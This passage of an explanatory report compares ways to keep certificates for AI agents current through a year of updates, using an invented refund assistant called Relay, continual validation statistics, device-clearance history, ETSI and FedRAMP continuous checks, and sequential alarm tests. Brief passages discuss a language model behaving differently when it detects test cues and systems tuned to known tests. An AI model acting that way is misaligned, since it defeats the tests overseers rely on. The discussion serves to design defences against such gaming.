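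Feng and colleagues' own policies require each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and they limit the errors that build up over repeated tests. In their simulations, these policies controlled bio-creep without blocking many good updates. A certification scheme could simplify this by comparing each update with only the January baseline and the best version approved since.

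Keeping old tests also helps, because new tests may not cover an old skill. *The Frontier Must Grow* allows accuracy to fall by at most two percentage points on a frozen set of general tasks and by at most five on the test set of any earlier release. A scheme that uses limits like these should measure the fall from a fixed score. Otherwise, small drops within the limit could add up over several releases.

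Baselines can also become outdated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual protection against bio-creep assumes that the data always come from the same distribution. When Kestrel Home opens its German shop, January's English conversations no longer represent Relay's customers. The auditor could run the January version on German conversations to get a new baseline. If the supplier has already withdrawn the old model, the auditor would have to judge Relay against an absolute limit instead, such as a 3% failure rate.

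### Validating an unlimited series of updates

Random error is a separate problem that grows with the number of audits. If an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing an audit, and Norvale submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. With 50 versions, it is 92%.

In October 2026 Sun and colleagues published continual validation, a method that keeps this risk below a set limit over a system's whole life. They developed it for AI agents that analyse data and make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a new feature in a shopping app increases purchases. They want to control false positives, in which the agent reports an effect that does not exist.

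The validator freezes each proposed version and runs it on newly simulated data in which there is no real effect, so every positive decision is a mistake. It repeats this in many scenarios, for example with different sample sizes or dropout rates. It then uses the number of mistakes in each scenario to calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate. The new version replaces the old one only if the bound is below the limit in every scenario.

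The confidence required rises with each attempt. If δ is the total risk the scheme accepts and δ₀ is a small part reserved for errors in a reference analysis, then update number r may use

δᵣ = 6(δ − δ₀) / (π²r²)

These shares shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them add up to only δ − δ₀. With the paper's values of δ = 0.5% and δ₀ = 0.1%, the first update may use a risk of 0.24% and the tenth only 0.0024%. Failed attempts count too, so a provider cannot keep resubmitting versions until one passes by luck.

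By the paper's main theorem, the probability of ever approving a version whose error rate in a tested scenario exceeds the validation limit is at most δ. This holds for any number of updates, even if somebody deliberately searches for a bad version that passes. The paper sets the validation limit at 4.52%, slightly below the 5% target for each decision, to allow for the small chance that a bad version has been approved. The number of simulations needed grows only logarithmically with the update number.

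Sun and colleagues tried the method on two agents, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposing ten updates in each of 20 runs. One agent decided whether a drug product delivers its active substance like a reference product does, and the other decided whether to launch new app features. Without validation, the agents' error rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With continual validation, neither rate exceeded 4.5%, and the agents had 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that they would have had with an ideal selection of safe updates.

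In the app experiment, a check that tested only for improvement did worse than having no check. It approved versions that were better at detecting useful features, including one that wrongly launched useless features 82% of the time. A check using a fixed set of test cases let through versions above the 5% target in a fifth of the runs in the drug experiment, but it let none through in the app experiment, where it performed slightly better than continual validation.

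The theorem assumes that real cases resemble the simulated ones, that the agent cannot tell the two apart, that it does not learn from one case to the next while a version is in use, and that any outside model stays fixed. An exception applies if the agent only chooses among a fixed set of analyses, each ending in a decision made by ordinary code. If a rule that accepts whenever any of those analyses would accept passes validation, the company can replace the model without new simulations.

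The guarantee also covers only the tested scenarios. When Sun and colleagues tried other scenarios on the drug agent, the error rate stayed within 5% in at least 666 of 690 cases and reached 5.8% in the worst one. Relay's photograph attack in September would be a much larger gap, because the validator would have no scenario with pale text in a picture until somebody thought to add one.

The framework can in principle control other kinds of error if the validator can calculate a reliable upper bound on them. A certifier could generate new improper refund requests for each version of Relay and require a failure rate below 3% in every category of fraud. That would suit a certificate better than some other statistical checks on updates, such as the one in *BRIDGE* (2026), which bounds how well its acceptance procedure works over a population of tasks, not how well one deployed model works. But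 simulating an angry or dishonest customer is harder than simulating a drug trial, and whether Relay described a policy correctly can be a matter of judgement.

### When an update affects another system

A new version of an AI system can pass all its own tests and still cause problems in other systems that rely on it. CERRE illustrates this with an invented hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to recommend a dose of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises the alarm sooner for those whom A rated as high-risk. System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly using C's predictions.

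The vendor of System A recalibrates its model on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A change control plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification under the AI Act. But a high-risk score now refers to a different group of patients. B and C may receive scores outside the range on which their vendors tested them, and C may perform worse although nobody has changed it. For example, if A stops rating some elderly patients as high-risk, C will raise the alarm later for them. D could then suggest sending one of them home too early.

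A delta audit of System A would find that it had become more accurate. To catch the problem, the auditor has to list the systems that use A's output as well as the parts of A that changed. A's vendor could then send the vendors of those systems old and new scores for the same patients, so they can repeat their own tests. A written contract between the systems, as Zheng and colleagues recommend, would also help. If it stated which patients a high-risk score refers to, the recalibration would visibly violate it.

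Only the hospital sees the whole chain, and may lack the staff to test it. CERRE asks how the Act's idea of substantial modification should apply when the risk comes from several systems together, and which company should be responsible. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the same difficulty in robots. A robot can fail even when each of its parts has passed verification, because the parts rest on incompatible assumptions. Monitoring between audits could reveal such a failure, but only after it has begun to affect patients.

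### Medical devices cleared by comparison

The United States has approved products by comparison for decades. Most regulated medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, and so on.

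Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). The implant, DePuy's ASR XL, had 95 different devices in its ancestry. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that the chain led back to three metal hips from before 1976, the year the US introduced this system of device regulation. Long before the FDA cleared the ASR XL in 2008, manufacturers had discontinued all three because patients needed repeat surgery far more often than with other hips.

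The ASR XL also combined three features that had each appeared in earlier devices, but never together. DePuy did not have to test the combination in a clinical trial. It later recalled the implant because too many patients needed further surgery. An Australian registry of joint replacements showed the higher rate of further surgery after nine months, so Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a trial might have found the problem.

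A single implant could be an unlucky case, but *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) covers 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Of these, 11.4% had a moderate or serious recall by the end of 2020. The probability of such a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval: 2.8 to 15.8) among devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than among devices whose predicates had none, though only 0.8% of devices were in the first group. Devices that cited more predicates also had somewhat more recalls, which fits the worry about combining features from several products.

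Other findings fit less well. Devices with an older "newest predicate" had slightly fewer recalls, so an old baseline is not always a bad one. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* reports that devices that had gone through premarket approval, the stricter route, were more likely to be recalled than 510(k) devices, with probabilities of 32.0% and 12.6% after nine years. The stricter route is meant for the most dangerous devices, so this difference does not show that comparison is safer. Recall rates alone therefore cannot show how much harm 510(k) clearance causes.

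The analogy between 510(k) clearances and AI certificates is strongest for long chains of updates in which each version is compared only with the last. It also applies to updates that combine changes tested separately, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o. It is weaker in other respects, because a 510(k) chain can link products from different companies and may begin with a device that nobody tested properly, whereas a delta audit should begin with a full audit of the same product. Testing Relay 2,400 times is also far easier than running a clinical trial, and Norvale can withdraw a bad version more easily than a manufacturer can recall an implant, which may have to be surgically removed.

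The hip implant also shows why certificates should record which earlier audits they rely on. If an auditor discovers that January's tests of Relay were faulty, every supplement that relied on them needs to be reviewed. Reconstructing these links afterwards is slow. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the origins of 77 meshes by extracting 771 links between devices from individual documents, some of which did not name the predicates. A certification scheme could avoid this work by giving every supplement a field that names the audit it relies on.

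### Reusing a model's assessment under the EU code

The EU allows a similar comparison for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers can meet some of their duties under the AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Providers that follow it assess systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and send the results to the EU's AI Office in a model report. They can skip part of this work if they judge a new model to be "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

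The earlier model must qualify as a safe reference model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers these risks, requires the provider to know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The model must also have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025.

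The provider then compares the two models separately for each systemic risk. It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model's scores on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The provider must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. It has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its model report.

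*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it may be able to rely on the assessment of Opus for Sonnet too.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes in its summary of the code that a qualifying model does not need independent outside evaluators. The provider also does not have to give outside researchers free access to the model after release or publish a summary of the model report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can skip the updates that the code otherwise requires every six months for the provider's most capable models.

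The benchmark condition makes this route more useful for a smaller model in the same family than for a successor, which will usually score higher. A successor needs its own full assessment, although the provider can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. The comparison is also better at measuring a model's capabilities than its behavioral tendencies. A less capable model could still be more deceptive, and light benchmarks might not detect this.

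The code protects better against long chains than 510(k) clearance does. A model that skipped part of the assessment because it was similar to another has not completed the full process, so it apparently cannot serve as a reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the skipped work. By contrast, UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explains that under 510(k), a device can still serve as a predicate after its maker has voluntarily recalled it.

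Under the exception, models released before July 2025 resemble the old hip implants, because they can serve as references without ever having been assessed under the code. But a new model can use the exception only if it is hardly more capable than a model from mid-2025, which now rules out the leading models.

The code also requires a provider to update its model report, even if the model has not changed, when it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. This could happen after a serious incident or a major improvement in testing methods. If the provider changes the model in a way that undermines that case, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Each updated report includes a version number, a date and a list of what changed and why, much like the supplement to Relay's certificate.

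## Continuous compliance through automated checks on the running system

Continuous compliance means repeated, mostly automated checking of a running system, with a conformity status that can change at any time. A delta audit starts when somebody reports a change, so it misses problems with other causes, such as customers asking new kinds of questions. Automated checks can catch some of these problems, and they run far more often than AIUC-1's quarterly retests. The most detailed description of the method for AI is *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*, published in January 2026 by ETSI, one of the EU's three official standards organisations. FedRAMP's newer certification path, 20x, applies a similar idea to cloud security.

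### From a legal requirement to a number

ETSI's method starts with scoping, in which the provider collects everything the system has to comply with, including laws, standards, customers' demands and the provider's own policies. Where these conflict, the law takes priority over harmonised standards, which take priority over industry practice and internal policy.

The provider then turns each requirement into something a computer can measure. It names the quality at stake, such as privacy, and lists the risks to it. For each risk, it writes a requirement that specifies a metric, a threshold and how often to measure it. It must justify the threshold by the system's intended use and record known sources of measurement error, including errors by any AI tool that does the testing. Stakeholders, such as customers and regulators, review and approve this plan before the checks begin.

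The plan also serves as the configuration file for software that gathers evidence such as logs and sampled outputs, compares the measurements with the thresholds, and reports whether the system is compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. If a check fails, the provider fixes the problem and the next round of checks shows whether the fix worked. A round can start on a schedule or after an event such as a drop in performance, and one always runs when the provider deploys a new model.

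When Norvale replaces Relay's model in April, the checks would therefore run on the new version immediately, without anyone first having to decide whether the change was material. But ETSI also calls for the plan to be approved again after "significant changes" to the system, its data or the requirements. It does not define "significant", so somebody still has to judge whether the old checks suit the new system.

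### Personal data in a support assistant

ETSI illustrates the method with an invented company whose AI assistant summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. The assistant might copy names, email addresses or phone numbers into its summaries or logs.

| Part of the plan | What the company specifies |
|---|---|
| Legal sources | Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Article 15 of the AI Act |
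| Qualities | Privacy and accountability |
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs |
| Frequency | Weekly and at every deployment |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries in which a scan detects personal data |
| Threshold | At most 0.5% |
| Measurement | A model that recognises names, plus pattern searches for email addresses and phone numbers |
| Evidence | Production logs and sampled outputs, with results kept for 180 days |

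The sample report for July 2025 gives a rate of 0.3%, so the assistant passes and its status is "conformant".

The requirement allows no personal data, but the threshold allows a detection rate below 0.5%. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scans raise false alarms, and that the engineering team judged this rate acceptable. If the scan covered 100,000 outputs and log entries, 0.3% would be 300 detections. Some might be order numbers that look like phone numbers, and others real breaches. The company could have someone read the flagged entries, and it could set a much stricter limit for confirmed leaks.

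The scan can also miss leaks. If it finds only half of them and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.3% means a true rate of 0.6%, which is over the limit. The sample report gives only the percentage, without the number of entries scanned, so readers can't judge how precise it is. Three detections in 1,000 entries would be compatible with a long-run detection rate of almost 0.8%, whereas 30 in 10,000 would make anything much above 0.4% unlikely. A monthly average can also hide a bad week, since three weeks at 0.1% and one at 0.9% average 0.3%.

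In ETSI's second example, a system that forecasts demand for an online retailer fails its check. The check looks for data drift, meaning that live data no longer resemble the data the model learned from. It uses the population stability index, which divides the data into bands and compares each band's share in training (pᵢ) with its share in live use (qᵢ):

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

If half of all orders came from phones during training and three quarters do now, the index is 0.27. The forecaster in ETSI's hypothetical example also scores 0.27, which is above its limit of 0.20. After three days above the limit, its status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has about a week to retrain the model on recent data and adjust the input scaling.

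Retraining on recent data will lower the index almost automatically, because the training data will then resemble the live data, but the forecasts could still be poor. Also checking the forecast errors would show whether the retraining had worked.

### When the requirement changes

If a new edition of the standard lowers the limit for personal data from 0.5% to 0.2%, the assistant's result of 0.3% fails, and the assistant loses its status although it hasn't changed. Because the software stores its results, a certification body could apply the new limit to all its certified systems on the day the edition appears, whereas a delta audit of each system would take weeks.

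This speed is possible only when a suitable metric already exists. Relay has none for July's rule on human approval, so Norvale would have to define one, such as the share of refunds above €50 without a recorded approval, with a limit of zero. Relay would fail as soon as the check went live, so the scheme would still need a transition period to give Norvale time to close the gap.

### Who decides on the status

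ETSI describes three ways of using the results. In self-assessment, the provider reviews its own report and records the status. In third-party assessment, an outside body receives the report and the evidence and reaches its own conclusion. In certification, an accredited certification body audits a report from either kind of assessment and issues, keeps or revokes a certificate. If the certification body's software reads the evidence continuously, it can renew or revoke the certificate automatically. ETSI calls this a "living certificate". The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body is liable for applying the decision rules correctly.

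On all three paths, the provider takes the lead in choosing metrics and runs the measurements. An outside assessor should verify or accept the plan "where applicable". A buyer should therefore ask who chose the thresholds and ran the tests behind a certificate, and who signed it.

Much of the evidence about an agent may belong to other companies. ETSI lets a provider's checks query a supplier's results through a software interface, so Relay's status could depend partly on that of the model inside it. If the model supplier reported a failure, the status of every agent built on that model could show it within hours. But a supplier's pass only means the model met the supplier's own thresholds. It does not show how the model behaves with Norvale's prompt and refund tool, so Norvale still needs to test the whole agent.

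ETSI's document is a technical specification, not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, and ETSI presents its method as one way to do so. ETSI also expects future harmonised standards to require continuous assessment.

### The Fraunhofer proof of concept

The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS played a key role in writing the specification, according to its publication *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*. Its researchers had already tried the method on a system that answers questions about medical images (Knoblauch and Shrestha, 2025, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*). They trained the system on ROCO, a public collection of radiology images, and converted part of a questionnaire on AI in medical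 devices into measurable checks. German notified bodies, the organisations that assess such devices for the EU market, wrote the questionnaire.

The demonstration shows that engineers can translate some written guidelines for a medical AI system into automated measurements. It covered one system and only some of the guidelines, so it cannot show how much of a full medical-device assessment the method could replace. It also did not test compliance with the AI Act. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, helped write the November 2024 version of the questionnaire, which left the Act's specific requirements for a later revision (Team-NB, 2024).

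A proof of concept also cannot show how often the status would be wrong over a year of updates, or whether patients would be safer. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) extends the method to general-purpose models and describes a "continuously valid declaration of conformity". Großmann also chairs ETSI's working group on AI testing. A trial on a commercial system with real updates, run by people who did not help design the method, would be more informative.

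### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP has more practical experience. Its 20x path relies on Key Security Indicators, which FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) describes as summaries of the capabilities that meet its security requirements. Providers can often check them automatically from a service's technical settings. The current list, *Key Security Indicators* (2026), includes logging every change to the service and giving each user or device only the access it needs.

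Providers must keep checking that they meet the indicators, a process FedRAMP calls persistent validation. For the second pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required them to check machines and software at least every seven days, or every three days at the higher security level, and everything else, such as staff procedures, at least every three months. Both a failed check and a breakdown in the checking process counted as security vulnerabilities. A provider whose scanner stopped working therefore had a problem to report, even if the last scan had passed.

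An outside assessor also reviews the automated checks. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an independent assessment of every indicator at least once a year for the three main certification classes. The assessor verifies that each measure exists and validates that it works. For a firewall, the assessor first confirms that the blocking rules are in place and then that they block traffic. For Relay, the assessor would find the approval step in the code and then request a €60 refund to see whether Relay waits for a person to approve it. Assessors must examine the measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, and may not rely on documents or screenshots alone.

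FedRAMP also publishes data formats for the evidence, so that agencies' software can read it. It publishes the rules as data too, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* points out that only this machine-readable version is authoritative. A provider's software can therefore detect a changed rule within minutes, although a person still has to work out what the new wording requires.

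Every three months, providers send their government customers a report. According to the law firm, it covers incidents, transformative changes, changes to the certification data and vulnerabilities the provider has decided to accept. FedRAMP recommends a review meeting three to ten business days later. A check may fail and pass again between two reports, so customers who want to know about short failures also need the check's results over time. In October, FedRAMP clarified that the metrics providers publish for each indicator should include the status of persistent validation.

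The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and covered services with low security needs. Platform28, a software vendor, reports that FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions and granted 13 authorisations, the first in under eight weeks. FedRAMP concluded that there was demand for the new path and that providers could meet its requirements through the indicators. These results show that the process is workable and fairly quick, but they don't measure whether the 13 services were more secure than others or how many problems the checks missed.

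The pilots' own standard also kept changing. Companies that passed the first pilot had up to 12 months to adopt the rules of the second, according to FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025). In the 2026 rules, FedRAMP removed ten indicators and turned their content into ordinary rules. On 13 October it linked 18 more detailed security controls to the indicator on limiting access, without changing the indicator's wording. After a revision like this, an automated check can still report a pass even if it no longer covers everything the indicator is meant to summarise.

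Like FedRAMP's categories of change, the indicators cover security and not how an agent treats customers.

### Requirements that are hard to measure

One FedRAMP indicator calls for providers to review and demonstrate executive support for their security goals. A provider could count the meetings at which executives discussed security, but the count would not show whether the executives would delay a product launch to fix a flaw. For such indicators, FedRAMP requires assessors to combine measurements with expert judgement.

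ETSI's method accepts a source of requirements only if somebody can derive metrics from it and audit it continuously. The automated status may therefore omit a duty such as treating customers fairly, or replace it with something easy to count, such as the average length of Relay's replies to different groups. To avoid misleading readers, a certificate could list the requirements that the checks do not cover and the date a person last examined each one.

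Even a good metric needs a threshold, and the provider often sets it. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* had providers in the pilots write their own goals for each indicator, with clear pass and fail criteria. This makes sense when services differ widely, but a company that expects a leak rate of 0.4% has a reason to choose a limit of 0.5%. The certification body could require the provider to fix the threshold before measuring anything. A scheme could also set a minimum for common risks, so two providers with the same status would have met at least that minimum.

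### Systems tuned to the checks

If Norvale knows which 200 refund requests Relay will face every week, it can adjust the prompt until Relay refuses all of them, but Relay may be no better at refusing other requests. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers naturally fix the failures they can see, but some companies do cheat. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

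A language model might also behave differently during a test without anyone intending it to. Test customers may write unusually tidy messages or use order numbers that don't exist, and a model can detect these clues. Like continual validation, checks that use artificial cases are reliable only if the system cannot distinguish them from real ones.

The best protection is for the certification body to control some of the tests. It could write its own refund requests, keep them secret, replace them after use and send them through Kestrel Home's website at unannounced times, as a customer would. It could then compare the results with those from the tests Norvale knows about. If Relay refused 99% of the known requests but only 91% of the secret ones, the 99% would be a poor guide to its real behaviour.

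An assessor can also examine real conversations afterwards. Relay can't have behaved differently in these, because nobody had chosen them for review when they took place. If 1% of conversations contain a serious error, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The assessor needs to draw the sample itself from the complete records, since Norvale could otherwise leave out the worst conversations. The assessor also needs permission to read customers' messages, or a reliable way to remove personal data first.

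### Wrong or fabricated evidence

Automated evidence can be wrong by accident. If an update moves Relay's logs to a new folder, a scan of the old folder will find no personal data and report a perfect result. An assessor can test for this by planting known faults, such as 50 invented names and phone numbers in the logs, and counting how many the scan finds. If it finds all 50, the assessor can be 95% confident that the scan detects at least 94% of leaks of that kind.

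Deliberate fabrication is harder to detect. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sold compliance automation software, of faking much of the evidence behind its customers' security reports. DeepDelver's *Delve* alleged that the company supplied records of board meetings, tests and processes that never happened, and that audit firms approved the reports without proper checks. Many of these were SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on a company's security controls. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* describes the supporting analysis of leaked drafts, in which 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports reportedly shared the same standard text. Some reportedly contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had submitted any evidence.

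Delve's founders deny the allegations, calling them a "coordinated smear campaign" that used fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). The allegations do not establish that fabrication took place. In discussing Delve, Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* cites an established case from financial auditing, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised the accounting firm BF Borgers in 2024 for fabricating audit documentation. That case did not involve automated compliance software, but it shows that hiring an outside auditor does not guarantee real evidence.

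If the allegations against Delve are true, individual customers and buyers would have struggled to notice, because each usually sees only one report. A scheme owner that receives every report could search for repeated text and for conclusions dated before the evidence. It has good reason to do so, because the harm extends beyond the company that falsifies the reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may also face liability.

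Sending evidence directly to the assessor helps only in part. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* describes a standard software interface that passes data from the provider's tools to outside auditors. Digital signatures can show that nobody altered the data on the way, but not that the data were true when the provider sent them. Assessors can test this better by comparing the data with records that the provider doesn't control. For example, Kestrel Home's payment company has its own list of refunds. If that list contains a €90 refund that is missing from Relay's log, the log is incomplete, even if its signature is valid.

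### Fifty checks a day

Honest and accurate checks still raise some false alarms, because measurements vary by chance. Suppose Relay faces 50 checks a day, and each has a 1% chance of failing when nothing is wrong. Over 30 days, the expected number of false alarms is

50 × 30 × 0.01 = 15

If the checks are independent, there is a 39% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day. A scheme that suspended the certificate after every failed check would suspend an agent with no faults on about 12 days a month. If one more alarm that month revealed a real fault in Relay, 15 of the 16 alarms would be false. Norvale's staff might soon stop investigating alarms carefully.

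Making each check harder to fail would reduce false alarms, but the checks would also miss more real faults. For the scheme to average only one false alarm a month, each check's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.07%. A fault that moves a measurement by three standard errors would trigger the original check 75% of the time, but the stricter one only 42% of the time.

Another option is to repeat a failed check on new data and raise an alarm only if it fails again. This would reduce the expected number of false alarms from 15 to 0.15 a month if the two results were independent, but they often aren't. For example, a scan that mistakes order numbers for phone numbers will make the same mistake the second time. A real fault also has to show up twice, so the scheme will miss it more often or find it later.

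Sequential testing makes better use of the data by adding up evidence over time, and it limits the risk of a false alarm however often anyone checks the results. Ordinary statistical tests are not designed for repeated checks. If someone applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to a growing set of results and checks it 20 times, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 25%.

Suppose Relay may wrongly grant at most 2% of improper refund requests, and Norvale wants to know quickly if the rate has risen to 5%. The test starts with a score of 1. Each wrongly granted refund multiplies the score by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and each correct refusal multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 100. If the true rate stays at or below 2%, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most 1%, even if the test runs for years. If the rate is 5% from the start,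 the alarm goes off after about 300 requests on average. At 10%, it takes about 80 requests.

The same method can control all 50 checks together. If each raises an alarm only at a score of 1,000, its lifetime risk of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, so the risk of any false alarm across all 50 is at most 5%. By comparison, the daily checks would produce about 180 false alarms a year. With the higher threshold, detecting a 5% failure rate would take about 450 requests instead of 300.

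A long period of good behaviour causes a further delay, because every correct refusal lowers the score. After months without problems, the score may be close to zero, and a sudden fault would need many failures to bring it back up. Norvale could restart the test at every deployment, or reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below that. Either change makes new faults easier to detect but weakens the lifetime guarantee, so there will occasionally be false alarms. The scheme then has to decide how many it can tolerate in a year, and whether an alarm should suspend the certificate at once or first give a person a few days to investigate. Immediate suspension may be justified for a leak of customers' addresses, while an investigation would usually be enough for a small rise in wrongly granted refunds.

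## The three methods compared over one year of changes

Relay's certificate runs from 2 February 2026 to 1 February 2027. In this invented but plausible year, twelve things happen that could make the certificate out of date. Four are new editions of the agent standard, published on 1 April, 1 July, 1 October and 1 January. Relay already meets everything in them except the July requirement that a human approve refunds above €50.

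Norvale makes six planned updates. It rewrites the prompt on 2 March, moves to a new model on 20 April, adds German on 8 June, builds the refund approval step on 20 July, gives Relay a tool for issuing vouchers on 2 November, and loosens the personal-data filter on 7 December. On 10 August the model supplier compresses its model to save money, without telling anyone. The share of improper refund requests that Relay grants rises from 2% to 5%. On 14 September a researcher publishes the photograph attack, and Norvale patches the filter the same day.

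Kestrel Home wants to know whether Relay, as it runs today, meets the current edition of the standard. The public claim is out of date on any day when nobody has checked the running version against that edition. If a check finds a failure and the certifier publishes it, the claim is up to date, because the shop knows that Relay doesn't meet the standard.

The comparison assumes that a full assessment takes six weeks, a delta audit takes two weeks, and a round of existing automated checks takes one day. If something changes during an assessment, the assessor starts again. The count leaves out the time needed to fix problems and check the fixes.

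### How each method handles the year

With a version-pinned certificate, the claim is current for 28 days, until Norvale rewrites the prompt, and out of date for the other 337. Norvale cannot avoid this by freezing Relay, because the supplier withdraws the old model in April. It could order a full assessment after each of the eleven changes it knows about, but these would take 66 weeks in total if each ran to completion. Most would have to restart before they finished, and the claim would still be out of date for 330 days.

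The supplier's change would also mislead anyone who relied on those repeated assessments. An assessor who began on 20 July and ran the refund tests before 10 August would issue a certificate on 31 August for a model that was no longer in use. The certificate would look current until the September patch. Comparing model names would not reveal the change, because the supplier kept the same name.

Under delta audits, each of the eleven known changes leaves the claim out of date for 14 days, which makes 154 days. Nobody reports the supplier's change, so it triggers no audit. The photograph patch affects refunds, so the auditor repeats the refund tests and, partly by luck, discovers the supplier's change on 28 September. The unreported change adds 35 days, for a total of 189. Without the attack, the next audit to repeat those tests might have been the one for the voucher tool, which ends on 16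 November.

These totals depend heavily on how long an audit takes. If each delta audit took four weeks, the known changes alone would leave the claim out of date for 271 days. Norvale could instead release its planned updates on the same days as the new editions, so that one audit covered both. Including the audit for the September patch, this would require five audits and leave the claim out of date for 70 days, but the voucher tool would be released too late for Christmas.

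Continuous compliance deals fastest with changes that existing checks cover. The new prompt, the new model, the approval step, the patch and the looser filter each leave the claim out of date for one day. German, vouchers and each new edition need new checks, which add 84 days if writing and approving them takes two weeks each time. The supplier's change adds about nine more days. A sequential test strict enough to run alongside 49 others needs about 450 requests to detect a rise from 2% to 5%, and Norvale runs 50 a day. The total is 98 days.

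More than half of that total comes from the four editions, so the main delay is the time people take to turn requirements into checks. If the standard's publisher released working checks with each edition, the total would fall to 46 days. But these figures apply only to requirements that a computer can check. Norvale's plan for handling a security breach, for example, would still depend on January's audit.

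| | Version-pinned certificate | Delta audits | Continuous compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned update | No longer covers the live agent; Norvale can order a full assessment | Two-week audit of what changed | Existing checks within a day; two weeks if new checks are needed |
| New edition | Still refers to edition 2026-1 | Two-week audit of the new requirements | Two weeks to write and approve checks |
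| September patch | Creates another uncertified version | Audit follows the release | Checks run within a day |
| Supplier's change | Triggers nothing | Triggers nothing; found on 28 September | Raises an alarm after about nine days |
| Days out of date | 337 | 189 | 98, for measurable requirements |
| What goes undetected | Any problem that arises after January's tests | Unreported changes, until an audit repeats the right test | Failures that no check measures |
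| Who bears the work | Norvale pays for full assessments; Kestrel Home compares versions | Norvale lists the changes; the auditor traces and tests their effects | Norvale maintains the checks and investigates alarms; the certifier reviews them |

None of the methods finds the photograph attack before the researcher does. Relay is vulnerable to it for 224 days, including days when every check is up to date.

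### The chance that an old claim is still true

An unchecked claim may still be true. Suppose each update has a probability p of breaking a requirement that the system previously met. The chance that one update breaks nothing is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent updates break nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose also that each new edition adds a requirement, and that the system fails it with probability q. The chance that the system meets the additions in all m editions is (1 − q)ᵐ. The chance that it meets the current edition is therefore

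(1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − q)ᵐ

With six updates, four editions, p = 5% and q = 15%, Relay has about a 74% chance of still meeting the original edition after one year and a 38% chance of meeting the current one. If the updates and editions are evenly spaced, its chance of meeting the current edition at nine months is 49%. These probabilities are illustrative guesses.

| Illustrative case | n | p | m | q | Meets original edition | Meets current edition |
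|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 5% | 4 | 15% | 74% | 38% |
| Also counting the patch and the supplier's change | 8 | 5% | 4 | 15% | 66% | 35% |
| Safer updates | 6 | 1% | 4 | 15% | 94% | 49% |
| Easier new requirements | 6 | 5% | 4 | 5% | 74% | 60% |
| One new edition a year | 6 | 5% | 1 | 15% | 74% | 62% |
| Weekly updates, each safer | 52 | 1% | 4 | 15% | 59% | 31% |
| Three years at the starting rates | 18 | 5% | 12 | 15% | 40% | 6% |

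The expected number of failures is n × p from updates and m × q from editions. In the starting case these are 0.3 and 0.6, so Norvale might gain more from preparing for the next edition than from testing its own updates more thoroughly.

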